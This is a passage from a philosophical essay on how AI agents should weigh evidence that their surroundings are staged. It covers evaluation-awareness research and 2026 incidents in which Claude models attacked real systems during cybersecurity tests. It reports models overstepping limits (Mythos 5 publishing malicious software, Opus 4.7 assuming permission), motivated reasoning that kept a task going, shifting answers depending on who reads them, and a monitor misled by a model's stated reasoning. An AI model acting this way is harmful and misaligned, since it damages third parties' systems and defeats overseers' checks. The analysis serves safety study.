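Internalists and externalists can also agree about what an agent should do. A classical internalist and an externalist who follows Gallow's rule both recommend that a model give the supplier's notice a credence of .64, although they disagree about what the model's evidence is.

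A model may not have a single set of credences. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed the probability axioms. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the models violated the axioms in more than half of the scenarios in almost every comparison. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. If these answers express credences, the credences may belong to a model in a particular conversation and not to the model as a whole. The model's evidence would then also differ between conversations.

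## When an agent suspects that its surroundings are staged

An agent that guards against forged input can also wrongly reject genuine input. Suppose a supplier posts a genuine notice, and the payments agent decides that the page is part of a test. It might ignore the notice, or handle the account carelessly because it thinks no money will move. In terms of the red wall example, this agent is in the good case but believes it is in the bad one.

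An agent that suspects its surroundings are staged is often right. Developers test models on invented companies and simulated networks before release, and Anthropic says many of its training environments are simulations too. Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

### What can separate a staged environment from a real one

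If a staged environment copies the real one exactly, every observation is equally probable in both. An agent that starts with credence .9 that its surroundings are staged will therefore stay at .9 however long it looks around.

Most staged environments are imperfect, and a flaw can be strong evidence of staging. A message supposedly from a colleague that reads as if a language model wrote it is much more probable in a test than in an office. Genuine-looking details are weaker evidence, because designers include them on purpose. If designers get each detail right 80% of the time, a correct detail has a likelihood ratio of only 1/.8, or 1.25, in favour of the environment being real. Twenty independent correct details would still have a combined ratio of about 87, which would lower the agent's confidence that its surroundings are staged from .9 to about .09.

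The agent could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the designers were unusually thorough, but such designers are rare. Suppose that only one staged environment in 1,000 is a complete replica of the internet, and the agent sees something that only the real internet or a complete replica could show. Its credence that it is in a staged environment should fall from .9 to .0009/.1009, or about .009. It could stay at .9 only if the agent had thought from the start that complete replicas were common. The most useful observations are therefore of things that designers would find hard to copy or do not control.

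A surprisingly late date should hardly change a model's credence that its surroundings are staged, because such a date is about as probable in real use as in a test. A model's training data ends before its release, so real use comes later than almost everything it has read. In one of the incidents described below, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took the year 2026 on the systems it reached as proof that someone had staged them. In a later Anthropic test, a model argued that security certificates from 2026 showed it was not on the real internet, because the year was really 2025.

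### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures it by asking models directly, and separates this ability from a model's tendency to wonder whether it is being tested and act on the answer. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which nine frontier models scored up to .83 overall and up to .95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score .5.

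A model with a good score can still be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations. If 1% of its conversations are tests, then out of 1,000 conversations it will suspect 9 of the 10 tests and 99 of the 990 real ones. When it suspects a test, its credence that it is in one should therefore be 9/108, or about .08. If 90% of its conversations were tests, the same suspicion would justify a credence of about .99.

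A model's written output is an incomplete guide to what it has recognised. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that do not reason before answering mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use their internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above .7 at the best layer. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but they may not draw any conclusion from it. Counting models' remarks can also overstate their awareness. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count "this might be a test" as evaluation awareness, although a model could sensibly say that with a credence of only .1 that it was being tested.

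Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do so, then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. The same paper cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Still, one evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, and METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, recommended deeper investigation of the problem when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

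### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

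An agent that conditioned on "there is no internet access here" would have to regard every real website as simulated. If it conditioned instead on having received a prompt that said so, and one such prompt in 1,000 is wrong, it would start with credence .999 that it had no internet access. An observation 1,000 times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation would lower that credence to about .5.

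In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems while believing them to be part of the exercise, though it noted that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The models described their targets differently:

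| Model | What it said about its targets | How the session went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It continued until the session timed out |
| An internal research model | They were part of a simulated replica of the internet | It stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | It continued until it lost access |
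| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It tried repeatedly to abandon the task, could not, and continued |

Judging by their own statements, two of the four models took their targets to be simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case, in which OpenAI models with accidental internet access broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in their exercise.

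### Whether Mythos 5 weighed the evidence fairly

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. It had some reason to think so, since it had read in the prompt that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the session, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the session, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence at only 1% of its steps. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because the copies saw each output without the earlier context, and an agent with good reason to expect a simulation can sensibly interpret the same output differently.

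Other results are harder to explain in this way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of 1,881, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it later stayed close to zero for a long stretch. Since most of what the model saw in the meantime looked real, an agent that conditionalised on it should have become more confident that its surroundings were real.

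The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%), although who reads the answer has no bearing on whether a website is real. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence about the target.

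Changing Mythos 5's stated view of whether its target was real did not reliably change its behaviour. When Anthropic edited the transcript at one point to make the surroundings look more real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

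In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model continued its attack even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. A false belief about being in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain what Mythos 5 does.

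### A replica of the internet and a question of permission

The internal research model investigated the question more thoroughly. When its target went offline, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real. The results were mixed. For instance, a security certificate matched the genuine one, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast to have come from far away. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

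By the earlier calculation, the model should have found a complete replica of the internet very improbable. Its interest in finishing its task may explain why it did not. Anthropic asked it to suppose that it knew its target was real, and in 225 of 300 answers it said it would not proceed. But in 210 of those 225 it carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

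Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was real, but it wrongly assumed that it had permission to act on it. It had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and assumed that the exercise included it. Adding a record of the company's long-standing website registration barely changed how often the model went on to interact with the site (67% of the time, compared with 69% without it). Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent can therefore have an accurate credence that it is on the real internet and still need a separate credence that it has permission to act there.

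Software that monitors an agent can repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor should have considered how likely a model was to make that claim on the real internet.

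### Acting on a credence of .9

Suppose that an act gains 1 if the setting is simulated and costs 100 if it is real, while holding back gains and costs nothing. If p is the agent's credence that the setting is simulated, the expected value of acting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 100 = 101p − 100.

| Credence that the setting is simulated | Expected value of acting |
| --- | --- |
| .90 | −9.10 |
| .95 | −4.05 |
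| .98 | −1.02 |
| .99 | −.01 |
| .999 | +.90 |

Acting on the suspicion is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the surroundings are staged, is above 100/101, or about .9901. An agent that is .9 confident that its surroundings are staged should therefore still behave as if they were real. For the same reason, someone who hears a fire alarm in a building where nine alarms in ten are drills should still leave.

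With stakes this high, Mythos 5's estimate of a 5% chance that its target was real was a good reason to stop, and so would a 1 or 2% chance have been. In the experiments, though, it stopped reliably only when it had unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It should have continued only if it had nearly unambiguous evidence that they were simulated.

The agent can also try to find out whether the setting is simulated, for instance by asking the operator. If it could learn this for certain before choosing, it would act in the simulated case and hold back in the real one, with an expected value of .9 × 1 = .9. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as it loses less than .9 in expected value. But the answer has to come from someone who knows how the environment works, and in the July incidents neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet connection.

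The calculation favours the act by assuming that it gains something in a simulation. If the simulation is meant to test whether the agent respects limits, breaking them there gains nothing, and no credence in being in a simulation would be high enough to justify the act.

### What Anthropic asks of its models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what the stakes would be if it were real, which is roughly the policy that follows from the calculation. The company's comments on the incidents go further. In July, it said that whatever Mythos 5 believed about its environment, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour. In September, it said it was concerning for a model to infer that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, whether or not the model is right about being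 in one, because models may be unable to tell reliably whether they are.

Its newer models follow this guidance better, but not consistently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the results hard to interpret. If the models had noticed genuine flaws in the simulation, they might have behaved better on the real internet, where those flaws would be missing. But the incidents show that models can also mistake the real internet for a simulation.

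Training may reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic built training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks designed to teach limits of this kind scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The released version scored about 4.1.

### Three accounts of a mistaken suspicion

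For a classical internalist, an agent that wrongly believes it is in a test may be entirely rational, since its twin in a perfect replica would have the same evidence. An agent that correctly believes it is in a simulation may have reached that belief through bad reasoning. Mythos 5's answers count against it on this view because they depended on who would read them and on what it had already decided to do.

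A worldly internalist could at first count "there is no internet access here" as part of the agent's evidence, unless she follows Comesaña in excluding whatever the agent infers. With that evidence, the agent would expect to gain from the harmful act. Once real websites start to appear, the internalist can say that they defeat the earlier appearance, but she has to explain how many websites are needed to do so. An agent that conditions on having received the prompt can calculate how many.

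Externalists can say that an agent looking at a real website has learned that it is real. On this view, the agent's evidence rules out a simulation, so a high credence that the website is simulated is irrational, however natural it seems. This criticism is harder to make if evidence is knowledge. Knowing something normally requires believing it, so an agent that doesn't believe the website is real doesn't know that it is, and therefore lacks that evidence. An externalist could avoid this result by counting as evidence whatever the agent is in a position to know.

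Gallow's rule gives such an agent more practical advice, because it accounts for how often the agent responds wrongly. The research model was really on the internet, but in 75% of replays it concluded that it was in a simulation. Suppose this figure is typical, and the model would always reach the same conclusion in a real simulation. Its conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of only 1/.75, or about 1.33. If it started with a credence of .9 that its surroundings were simulated, reaching that conclusion should raise its credence only to about .92, well below the .99 it would need to act.
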